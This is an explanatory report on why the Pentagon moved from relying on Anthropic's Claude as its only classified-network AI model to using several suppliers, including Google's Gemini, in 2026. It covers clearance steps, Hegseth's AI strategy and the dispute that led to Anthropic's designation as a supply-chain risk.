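# Why the Pentagon said it would not rely on one AI supplier when it expanded classified use of Google's Gemini in April 2026

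## How one company's model became the only one on classified networks, 2025

On 28 April 2026 Cameron Stanley, chief digital and AI officer of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War), confirmed to CNBC that the department was expanding its use of Google's AI model, Gemini. He also said that "overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing." Until that February, the Pentagon had relied on one vendor for its classified networks, where the only frontier model was Claude, made by Anthropic, of San Francisco. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time.

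On 27 February 2026, after a dispute over what the military could do with Claude, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and stop using its products within six months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a background paper for members of Congress. When Stanley argued for using more than one supplier two months later, his department had already begun removing its main classified supplier.

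It therefore matters when officials began to want several suppliers. If they already did before they fell out with Anthropic, the dispute sped up an existing policy. If they began only during the dispute, the argument looks more like a justification for replacing one company. Public statements from December 2025 support the first reading, although officials gave different reasons then than Stanley did.

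### Who decides

Hegseth, as secretary, makes the final decisions. Below him, Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, is responsible for AI as under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Michael negotiated with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*.

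Michael controls the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which signs the contracts with AI companies. The CDAO became fully operational in 2022 as a merger of several older units, and at first it answered to the deputy secretary. DefenseScoop's *An early look at the Pentagon’s plan to deliver AI at scale* (2025) reports that Michael's office took it over in August 2025. By then the CDAO had lost many senior leaders and technical staff to the administration's workforce cuts, and Michael was setting aside time every Tuesday to recruit replacements. He told reporters in December 2025 that the office had largely managed in-house analytic tools and explored the military's data, and that he now meant to use it to push commercial AI into everyday work, according to Nextgov's *More AI tools coming in days or weeks, Pentagon R&D chief says* (2025).

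Doug Matty led the CDAO in mid-2025. Stanley held the post by the following spring, when DefenseScoop (2026) named him alongside Michael. Stanley spoke to CNBC as the head of an office inside Michael's directorate. Michael's remarks are the best public evidence of what the directorate intended in 2025.

### What a model needs before it can run on a classified network

The Pentagon keeps unclassified and secret work on separate networks, NIPRNet and SIPRNet. It also sorts cloud services into "impact levels" by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Impact Level 5 (IL5) covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Impact Level 6 (IL6) covers information up to the secret level, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. Officials also refer to an Impact Level 7, a label used in a Pentagon announcement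 quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), but public documents describe that level in much less detail. The cloud security guide from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which authorizes cloud services for the Pentagon, leaves work above secret to other policies, according to DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025). The steps below therefore describe the route to a secret network.

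Frontier models need large data centers, and only certain clouds are cleared for secret data, which the Pentagon classes as Impact Level 6 (IL6). AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has IL6 approval for its Secret Region, while its GovCloud regions are approved for levels 4 and 5. Users can reach an IL6 service through SIPRNet, the military's secret network, but not through NIPRNet, its unclassified one, according to *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6*, a guide from the security firm Coalfire. A company whose model works at IL5 must therefore install it again in a different environment before anyone on a secret network can use it.

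The service then needs security approval. For IL6, assessors start from the "High" tier of FedRAMP, the government's general cloud security program, and add controls specific to the Pentagon, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. Coalfire counts 94 further controls or enhancements for a service hosted in one of the Pentagon's own data centers. DISA reviews the service, and the "mission owner", the part of the Pentagon that will use it, gives the final sign-off, according to Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG*.

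A model that has passed all this is still only a text box on a secure computer. To be of much use to an analyst or a planner it has to work inside the software where the military keeps its data, and someone has to build that connection. The most important such software is the Maven Smart System, a command and targeting tool from the data company Palantir. (It shares a name with Project Maven, the military AI program from which Google withdrew in 2018.)

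Claude got through these steps early because Anthropic used other companies' clearances and software that officials were already using. In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that Claude 3 and 3.5 were available to defense and intelligence agencies inside Palantir's AI Platform. Palantir hosted the models in an AWS-supported environment that already had IL6 accreditation. Palantir and AWS were among a small number of companies with that accreditation.

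It is unclear exactly when Claude first reached a classified network. Anthropic stated in June 2024 that it was the first AI company to deploy frontier models on classified government networks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* dates the company's Pentagon clearance to late 2024. Both may be right, since "government networks" includes those of agencies outside the Pentagon. Either way, Anthropic had a lead of at least half a year when the Pentagon signed its first large contracts with frontier AI companies.

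### Why switching is slow

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones." The delay comes from the security reviews a replacement has to clear and from the existing integrations, which engineers have to disconnect one by one. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, described software changes at the Pentagon as "excruciating" and said that installing Microsoft Office could take months.

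Staff also have to adjust to a new model, because every model makes its own kinds of mistakes. Those who have used Claude for months know which of its answers to double-check. Kahn worries that they will keep looking for Claude's errors while the new model makes different ones. The heaviest users, who have built the most customized ways of working, are most at risk.

Michael gave a similar account in 2026 when he explained why he had not turned to other companies. He told a conference in Washington that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that integrating a model into classified systems took far more work than putting software on a public cloud (Defense One, *Pentagon will 'never again' rely on a single AI provider, official says*). He had reason to overstate the difficulty, since his department had let the situation develop. But Kahn has no such reason, and her account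 agrees with his. The six months that the government allowed for removing Claude also suggests that the work is difficult.

In a statement quoted by the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic listed intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. Kahn described a more modest role for it, as a chatbot that sat on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. These descriptions are compatible, because even a tool that only summarizes documents can be hard to do without once planners depend on the summaries.

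*Single-supplier dependence* means having only one company whose model can do a given job on a given network. *Vendor lock-in* means that changing suppliers takes so much time or money that the buyer stays with the current one. The two tend to occur together but need different remedies. A second approved model ends the dependence as soon as it can do the same job, but it does much less to reduce lock-in if integrations and staff habits still fit the first model.

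The Pentagon had already faced the problem of relying on one supplier when it bought cloud computing. Its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract covers several cloud companies. Rand Waldron, a vice president at the cloud company Oracle, told Nextgov that this contract and a similar arrangement, the Commercial Cloud Enterprise, were a blueprint for how the Pentagon would buy AI. Defense One reported Waldron as saying that defense officials were asking cloud providers to make their systems connect with one another to avoid lock-in. He understood their reasoning to be that a buyer who goes "all in" on one model may need to go all in on another six months later. Oracle sells cloud services to the Pentagon and benefits from this approach.

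The precedent is also limited because someone still has to get each product approved and working, even when a contract with several companies lets the Pentagon order from any of them. The Pentagon had this problem with AI models in 2025.

### Four contracts, one classified model

On 14 July 2025 the CDAO (2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and xAI (Elon Musk's company, the maker of Grok). The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps toward a goal instead of answering one question at a time. Matty spoke of uses in warfighting, intelligence and business systems. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not specify which missions the work would support.

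The $200 million was a maximum, and the agreements were for experiments. Anthropic described its own as a two-year prototype "other transaction agreement". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* explains that this type of agreement lets the Pentagon pay for research and prototypes without following all the rules of ordinary contracts. The CDAO's announcement did not mention classified networks. From July 2025 the Pentagon formally had four frontier suppliers on equal terms, but only one of them on its classified networks.

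The sources closely agree that Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified networks, though many of them lead back to Anthropic. The company called Claude "the only frontier AI model on the Department's classified systems", a description the Congressional Research Service (2026) quoted in March. *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei’s principled stand* (Gioino, 2026) reported that only Anthropic, of the four contractors, had a model authorized for those networks. Bloomberg Government wrote that until recently Anthropic had provided the only AI system able to operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Scientific American called Claude the only large language model "publicly known" to be running there, which is probably the safest wording because so much about classified systems is secret. The strongest confirmation is Michael's "single-threaded" remark, because it came from the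 buyer and reflected poorly on him.

Anthropic's head start was much of the reason the other three contracts changed so little. When Anthropic won its July award, Claude was already part of "mission workflows on classified networks" through Palantir. Anthropic also had Claude Gov, a set of models it had built for national security customers, running on AWS. Its rivals had to begin near the start of the process.

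The July contracts also did not settle where the companies' models could run. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to put ChatGPT on the Pentagon's unclassified portal. The company said that any extension to classified networks would need a separate agreement, according to Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*. Google and xAI had signed similar deals earlier. OpenAI also reportedly believed that it had to improve ChatGPT's safety features before using it on classified networks, wrote Nguyen (2026) in *Pete Hegseth’s Pentagon AI bro squad includes a former Uber executive*.

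Michael has also pointed to differences in the companies' effort. He said in March 2026 that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded", while its competitors had been less aggressive in courting large organizations and in providing forward-deployed engineers, whom a vendor sends to work inside a customer's offices (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). This explanation fits what is known about integration, because such engineers do the slow part of that work. It also places the responsibility on the companies, although the Pentagon could have paid for a second integration at any point after July 2025. No second frontier model was running on its classified networks by the end of that year.

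The Pentagon may already have been required to avoid relying on one company. Nguyen reported that a 2024 Biden administration national security memorandum directed it to keep contracts with at least two frontier AI companies cleared to handle classified information, so that trouble at one could not bring down a whole system. She added, citing an unnamed source, that the Trump administration had been trying to fix this weakness since the summer of 2025. If her account is right, the Pentagon knew about the danger in principle long before its quarrel with Anthropic. But the account rests on her reading of the memorandum and one anonymous source, so it is weak evidence on its own.

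### GenAI.mil and the plan of December 2025

The Pentagon's big AI launch of 2025 was on its unclassified network. On 9 December it opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial AI models for about three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors, with Gemini as the only model at launch. Google Cloud (2025) announced that the CDAO had chosen its Gemini for Government as the first AI on the portal, with authorization at IL5. According to Joint Base San Antonio, users need a military access card and must be on the unclassified network to open the site. Michael said that his staff and Google's engineers had built the system in about three months.

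By the end of 2025 the Pentagon therefore had one prominent model for unclassified work, Gemini, and one for classified work, Claude. But Gemini was not unclassified users' only way to reach a frontier model. The CDAO had said in July that it was giving several commands and offices access to many recent models through an Army system. The Pentagon's launch release (War Department, 2025) also called Gemini "the first of several" frontier AI capabilities on the portal. Michael confirmed that other companies' products would follow, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’* later reported that the Pentagon had expected models from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic soon after the launch. Grok and ChatGPT were eventually added, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT,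 Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

On 8 December, Michael told reporters that he would soon push AI tools to some or all of the Pentagon's three million users "at different classification levels", and he credited progress by Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Google with making this possible. DefenseScoop noted that he did not explain how the existing contracts would fit into the plan. At the launch the next day, he spoke of taking models to "the higher classification levels" but did not say whose models.

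The third and clearest statement came in an interview on 9 December with TBPN, a technology talk show. A host asked whether the military might eventually combine models from different companies, as many startups do. Michael answered that "ideally" the Pentagon would have all four companies' models, in their newest versions, "at every classification level". This aim had no date or budget attached, but he had said plainly, about eleven weeks before the order against Anthropic, that he wanted several suppliers on classified networks.

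It also came before the event that led to the public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In early January 2026 US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with some help from Claude, and Anthropic's questions about that use alarmed the Pentagon. Private disagreement may have begun in December or earlier. The Congressional Research Service describes the dispute as "reportedly months-long" by the end of February, and Gioino wrote on 21 February that contentious negotiations had been going on "for months". Still, nothing in the TBPN interview suggests that Michael was preparing to do without Anthropic. He counted it among "four national champions" and used Claude as his example of a model that staff might choose for writing code.

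He explained in that interview that different models suit different tasks and that the Pentagon wanted to benefit from competition between the companies. He also said that higher classification levels would allow more complicated work. He accused the previous administration of wanting a single company to win so that it could control what AI produced. That accusation is hard to reconcile with the two-company rule that Nguyen attributes to the same administration.

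By Michael's own account, the Pentagon planned to have several suppliers on classified networks before its leaders became alarmed about having only one. He said in March 2026 that after the Maduro raid he asked himself what would happen if the software failed or refused a request during the next operation. He took the question to Hegseth, and it was "a whoa moment for the whole leadership" to find the Pentagon so dependent on one provider with no alternative, Ma reported. The December plan also included Anthropic. As late as 10 February 2026, Michael was still telling technology executives, including Anthropic's rivals, that the military aimed to have their models on both unclassified and classified networks, according to two people who spoke to Jeans and Seetharaman of Reuters.

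## Hegseth's "AI-first" strategy, January 2026

In December 2025, Michael said he wanted four companies' models at every classification level. When Hegseth set the Pentagon's AI policy a month later, he demanded systems with replaceable parts and fast access to the newest models. He referred to leading "models" in the plural but did not require a second supplier on any network.

The policy is a six-page memorandum dated 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. The Department of War (2026) released it on 12 January as its AI Acceleration Strategy. Hegseth presented it that day in a speech at SpaceX's launch site in Texas, hosted by Elon Musk. The department released two more memorandums with it, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Accelerate like hell’* (2026). One grouped six technology offices, including the CDAO, under Michael. The other separated the Pentagon's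 financial data from a new War Data Platform.

### What "AI-first" means

Hegseth directed the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force "across all components, from front to back". Staff were to rebuild processes the way they would have designed them if today's AI had existed at the time. In *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he said that the military would not win by "sprinkling AI onto old tactics like digital pixie dust."

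This definition makes it riskier to rely on one supplier. An office that has rebuilt its planning around a model may no longer have the people or procedures to work without it, whereas one that only uses a chatbot to edit memos can go back to doing that by hand.

Hegseth used deadlines and budgets to enforce the strategy. Every military department, combatant command and defense agency had 30 days to name at least three AI projects of its own. Exercises that made no meaningful use of AI and autonomous systems would have their funding reviewed.

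At the center of the strategy were seven "pace-setting projects". Each had a single leader, who reported monthly to the deputy secretary and to Michael and had six months to show a first version to users. Three of the projects concerned fighting:

- Swarm Forge tries out tactics with and against AI-enabled systems.
- Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.
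- Ender's Foundry builds simulations.

Two of the strategy's projects concern intelligence. Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Project Grant is about deterrence, but its public description is too vague to show what its staff would build.

The last two, Enterprise Agents and GenAI.mil, were for everyday work across the department. Hegseth wanted GenAI.mil, then an unclassified portal, to offer America's leading models to all staff "at all classification levels". This is as close as the strategy came to making Michael's December aim official.

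### The terms for suppliers

Five of Hegseth's instructions affected AI companies directly. He set deadlines for only two of them, counted from 9 January.

| Instruction | Who had to carry it out | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrange with AI companies for the Pentagon to field their latest models within 30 days of public release | CDAO | None for making the arrangements |
| Set benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion in buying models | CDAO | 90 days (9 April 2026) |
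| Put standard "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | 180 days (8 July 2026) |
| Enforce modular designs that other companies can connect to | Program managers buying AI | None |
| Set up a monthly board that can waive rules not required by statute | Michael | None |

The 30-day provision responded to a complaint that the Pentagon "cannot be working off models that are months or years old." Hegseth told the CDAO to agree with AI companies on a schedule that "enables" deployment within 30 days of a model's public release, and to make this a primary criterion in future purchases. This is slightly weaker than promising to install every new model within a month, but it was still very ambitious for classified networks. It probably favors a company already on those networks, which only has to update its model.

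Hegseth wrote that modular designs "must enable component replacement at commercial velocity". Program managers were to make suppliers open their interfaces and document them well enough for another company to connect its product "without prime contractor support". The prime contractor is the company that holds the main contract, as Palantir does for the Maven Smart System. If program managers enforced this rule for Maven, a rival AI company could connect its model without Palantir's help.

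That would reduce vendor lock-in, but single-supplier dependence would last until someone actually installed a second model.

The "any lawful use" requirement began with this memorandum. The requirement lets the government use a model for anything the law allows and bars the company from adding its own limits. Hegseth also wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." Usage policies are the rules AI companies set for their customers. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, argues that Hegseth's sentence applies to the safeguards built into a model as well as to contracts. On her reading, the Pentagon does not want to rely on a model that refuses a lawful request because of its maker's safety policy.

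Hegseth did not say whether officials had to rewrite existing agreements, but Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, reads the memorandum as putting Anthropic's existing arrangements in conflict with the new policy. Hegseth's phrase for the contracts, those "through which AI services are procured", seems broad enough to cover a company like Palantir that builds someone else's model into its own software. The Pentagon had not published the contract language by February, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), an analysis by government contracts lawyers.

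This requirement could shrink the pool of suppliers, since it rules out any company that insists on its own limits. Anthropic insisted on such limits, and Tillipman traces its dispute with the Pentagon to the memorandum. Hegseth was asking for the leading models at every classification level, but Anthropic, the only company already on classified networks, would not meet his condition.

The objectivity benchmarks could also exclude companies, though it is harder to tell which. Hegseth wanted no models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interfered with truthful answers, and he left the CDAO to work out how to measure that. In October, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that a senior contracting official had sent acquisition leaders guidance on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI purchases.

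### Replaceable suppliers, but no required number

Hegseth expected to use more than one company's models. He told the SpaceX audience that "very soon" the world's leading models would be on every unclassified and classified network in the department. The Department of War's press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, gave Gemini and Grok as examples of what GenAI.mil would offer.

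Hegseth expected the Pentagon to use several suppliers but did not require it. He set no minimum number of models for any network or task, and he did not ask for a backup or say what commanders should do if a company withdrew its model or went out of business. Neither of his two primary criteria for buying models, the speed of updates and objectivity, gives officials a reason to pay for a second supplier. The memorandum's passage in favor of competition is mostly about small teams inside the Pentagon competing to put AI to use.

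Hegseth's speech came closer to arguing against concentration. He recalled the "Last Supper", a dinner a generation earlier at which one of his predecessors had urged defense companies to merge, and blamed the mergers for "soaring costs, sluggish delivery and stagnant innovation." But he was talking about weapons makers, and his complaint was that a market with too few companies is slow and expensive. Stanley's April warning about "overreliance on one vendor" is related, but it also covers the risk that the vendor stops supplying.

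The memorandum may omit the danger of relying on one supplier because of when it was drafted. Michael said he became alarmed about having one classified supplier after the Maduro raid in early January. The memorandum is dated the same week as the raid, but its reference numbers end in "25", which suggests that officials began drafting it in 2025.

The additional models also arrived late. Hegseth said in his January speech that Grok would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main unclassified portal, "later this month". Grok and ChatGPT joined on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), so for more than seven months after the speech the portal lacked the second supplier he had announced.

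The choice of Grok also raised a question about motives, because Michael had owned shares in xAI while in office. Representative Ro Khanna asked him about them at a House hearing on 14 May, according to Rev's transcript, *Military Innovation Hearing*. Michael said he made about a fivefold gain when he sold them. He testified that an earlier CDAO chief had signed xAI's contract before Michael oversaw the office, and that once he did, he recused himself from all xAI matters until he had sold the shares. Khanna said he was satisfied.

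### Stanley's appointment and his account to Congress

Hegseth named Cameron Stanley head of the CDAO in his SpaceX speech. The post had been open for about a month. Matty had left to work on the Golden Dome missile defense project, and Andrew Mapes was filling in, according to ExecutiveGov. The memorandum gave the CDAO most of the work of carrying out the strategy, including the schedule for new models and the measures of how fast each project was moving.

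Stanley had led Project Maven from 2021 to 2022 and then served as chief data officer for the Pentagon's intelligence and security directorate, according to *Cameron Stanley*, his official biography from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). He came to the CDAO from AWS, whose cloud had helped bring Claude onto classified networks. In March he told contractors that the Pentagon's earlier approach to AI had been "piecemeal", GovCon Wire's *War Dept Shifting From AI Strategic Enablement to Delivery Focus, Says CDAO* (2026) reported. He wanted to get important tools to the troops as fast as possible.

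Stanley gave Congress his fullest explanation of the strategy at the May hearing. In his *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) presented it as a set of lessons from Project Maven and later AI efforts. He argued that the Pentagon should use commercial technology instead of competing with it, put engineers alongside the troops who will use their tools, and run short, focused projects because traditional programs are too slow. He also called for better data systems, cheap drones and much more computing power.

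In the statement, Stanley worried about losing computing power. He described Iranian strikes on commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, then proposed three tiers of data centers, the smallest of which troops could move and replace quickly. He did not mention Anthropic or the risk of depending on one company's model, which he had raised with CNBC sixteen days earlier.

Hegseth proposed making Palantir's Maven Smart System a department-wide "program of record", which would give it an established place in the Pentagon's plans and budget. This would make Palantir harder to replace, but it need not make the Pentagon dependent on one AI model, because Maven can run models from several companies.

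Stanley came closer to the subject when Representative McGuire asked whether one large language model could do everything that every user needs. He answered "No" and said that the CDAO was trying to use "a wide variety of models" on its unclassified, secret and top secret networks, to have the best technology for each question. Michael had given much the same reason in December. Both men were describing the benefits of choice, which exist even if a buyer has no fear that a supplier will fail. The omission of Stanley's April argument from his seven-page statement does not show that he had dropped it, but he evidently did not regard it as one of the strategy's main lessons.

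### Why speed favors the supplier already installed

Stanley's figures suggest that an AI-first force could lose a lot if a supplier failed. He told Congress that Maven had more than 50,000 users and that, together with the War Data Platform, it had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the campaign against Iran. Not all of that work depended on a language model, but Claude was running inside Maven and proposing targets, according to *Washington Post* reporting that Tillipman cites. The *Post* also reported that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. That dependence is a strong practical reason to have a second model in place in advance.

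The strategy's deadlines, however, gave officials a reason to choose models that already worked on the network. A project leader with six months to show results has little time to wait for a new company's security approval. Hegseth also told the CDAO to measure how much people used each AI system and what it did for their missions, and to base future funding mainly on those measures. This favored installed models, because a model still awaiting approval has no users to count.

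Hegseth's effort to cut bureaucracy could have helped newcomers. The memorandum pushed Pentagon offices to accept one another's security approvals, and Michael's board could waive many of the rules that slow new products. Contracting did get faster. Stanley said in his written statement that the CDAO could now award some agreements in as little as 45 days, and he told the hearing that it had taken as few as six days.

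After signing a contract, the Pentagon still had to get the model running on its networks. Stanley told McGuire that secret and top secret systems needed "more bespoke engineering" than the unclassified portal, and that this work was continuing. Replacing Claude took longer than the six months allowed by the February order, even though officials had fast-tracked the migration. On 11 September, two weeks after the deadline, the Pentagon was still preparing to move the last of its classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

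## The order to stop using Anthropic, and the first arguments against a single supplier, February and March 2026

In January 2026, Hegseth made "any lawful use" terms a rule for every AI contract, but the Pentagon had been pressing Anthropic to accept them since the previous fall. During talks about whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal, the Pentagon told Anthropic that it would have to drop all its restrictions on military use of the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts. The demand came in September 2025 and was an abrupt change, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) in a related case. Until then, the company argues, officials had used Claude under its restrictions without objecting.

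Michael's December remarks are weaker evidence than they first appear, because he was already negotiating with Anthropic over its terms when he spoke to TBPN on 9 December. He had met its leaders about them five days earlier, and he may have wanted several suppliers partly because Anthropic was being difficult. Still, no official is known to have threatened to drop Anthropic by then.

### Anthropic's two limits

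Michael first read Anthropic's terms in August 2025, when he took over the Pentagon's AI work. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", including planning a strike with missiles or bombs. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks. By January 2026, its policy for Pentagon work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

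The company kept two limits, which Amodei (2026) explained on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. One ruled out mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei worried about data the government can already buy legally, such as records of people's movements and web browsing. Each record reveals little, but a powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and he argued the law had not caught up with this.

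The other limit ruled out fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei wrote that these weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable.

Michael objected mainly to relying on exceptions to Anthropic's terms. He told Pirate Wires that he spent three months testing the terms against imagined emergencies. In one, hundreds of drones attack a base while people there are asleep, and an AI system shoots the drones down with a laser. In another, troops have 90 seconds to stop a hypersonic missile. By his account, Anthropic was willing to make exceptions in such cases, but he concluded that nobody could list in advance every exception a department of three million people might need.

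He also said that Anthropic's leaders told him to call them whenever he needed another exception, and that this would be useless with a missile in the air. In a court declaration, he said they told him this at the 4 December meeting. Anthropic has called his account "patently false", according to Semafor reporting cited by Pirate Wires. The district court found no evidence that the company had sought any role in military operations beyond its usage policy.

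On 26 February, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But he said it would not let "ANY company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic*).

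If Parnell was right, the two sides agreed about what the military should do with Claude and disagreed only about who should decide. Michael's examples suggest they also had practical differences. He wanted automated missile defense for attacks that leave people no time to react, although he said Anthropic was open to that. He also objected to Anthropic's proposed wording on surveillance. In All-In's *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), a podcast interview, he said the wording was so broad that looking up one person's LinkedIn page could have broken the terms.

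### The ultimatum

Relations got worse after the raid that captured Maduro in early January. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an unnamed senior official said that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether the military used Claude in the raid, and had implied disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with any partner beyond routine technical matters. Neither side disputes that Amodei later assured the Pentagon, before the February order, that Anthropic had no objection to how the military had used Claude.

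The same official told Axios in mid-February that the Pentagon might cut ties with Anthropic but would need "an orderly replacement". The official conceded that this would be hard to arrange quickly because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialized government work. The official also claimed that one of the other three suppliers had accepted the Pentagon's terms and that the remaining two were more flexible than Anthropic. By 19 February the Pentagon was threatening to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

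Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make it provide Claude without the limits.

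The Pentagon had contracts with other vendors, but none of them had a frontier model on its classified networks. Before the meeting, a defense official said that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now", according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act also showed how much the Pentagon needed Claude. If he had carried it out, the military would have continued to depend on Claude, but from a supplier forced to provide it.

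Amodei refused on 26 February, writing, "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request." He called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. He also said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier and that Anthropic would help with the transition. Anthropic said the Pentagon's latest draft had made "virtually no progress" on the company's two limits, according to Toropin and O'Brien (2026), in *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*. Michael replied on X that Amodei had a "God-complex" and wanted to control the US military personally.

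Some people who might have backed the Pentagon did not. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had led Project Maven when Google's employees protested against it, called Anthropic's limits "reasonable". He wrote that large language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings". Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, thought the Pentagon was being unprofessional and asked why it was arguing with a strategic supplier in public.

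### What each order covered

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that Anthropic was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the Pentagon, and told federal agencies to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that the company had shown "arrogance and betrayal" and wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military."

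The formal designation followed the next week. Hegseth's letter was dated 3 March, and Anthropic received it on the evening of 4 March. News reports date the designation to 3 or 5 March, and many do not distinguish it from the two posts. Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products.

| Date (2026) | Act | Whom it covered |
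| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 February | Trump's post | Every federal agency. Those already using Anthropic's products, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase them out. |
| 27 February | Hegseth's post | Pentagon officials, whom he told to make the designation. He also forbade all military contractors, suppliers and partners to do any business with Anthropic. |
| 3 March | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Anthropic, as a contractor or subcontractor on the Pentagon's national security systems. |
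| 3 March | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Anthropic, as a contractor or subcontractor on any Pentagon work. |
| 5 or 6 March | Davies's memorandum | All parts of the Pentagon, which had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and contractors, which had the same time to stop using them on Pentagon work. |

The differences mattered most to contractors. Google and Amazon each own at least a tenth of Anthropic, according to Anthropic's brief, and both do business with the military. Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have forced them to choose between Anthropic and the military. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) disputed this the same day, arguing that a designation could legally affect only the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts.

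Michael also described a narrower ban than Hegseth had. He told All-In that Boeing could use Claude to build commercial jets but not fighters. On 24 March a government lawyer, Eric Hamilton, conceded in court that Hegseth's post had no legal effect, S&P Global reported. Two days later a federal judge suspended both posts and the § 3252 designation, but not the § 4713 designation.

Davies would consider exceptions only for critical national security work "where no viable alternative exists", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. In the same memorandum, she called Anthropic's AI an unacceptable risk on any Pentagon system. She was still prepared to let some units keep using it because they might have nothing to replace it with.

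### The reasons officials gave for the order

Pentagon officials complained that Anthropic limited what they could do with Claude, and that they had no other frontier model on their classified networks. The second problem made the first worse, because a refusal matters much more when no other model can do the job. Switching to a single supplier that sets no limits would resolve the first complaint but not the second, which calls for adding suppliers and, if possible, keeping Anthropic.

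Trump and Hegseth publicly justified the order by citing the limits and Anthropic's behavior, and neither mentioned dependence in his post. Trump wrote "We don't need it" about the company's technology, and Hegseth promised "a seamless transition to a better and more patriotic service", which sounds like one replacement. Hegseth's ultimatum also suggests that dependence was not the main concern. If Anthropic had accepted his terms, he would have kept it, and it would have remained the only classified supplier until another company's model was ready.

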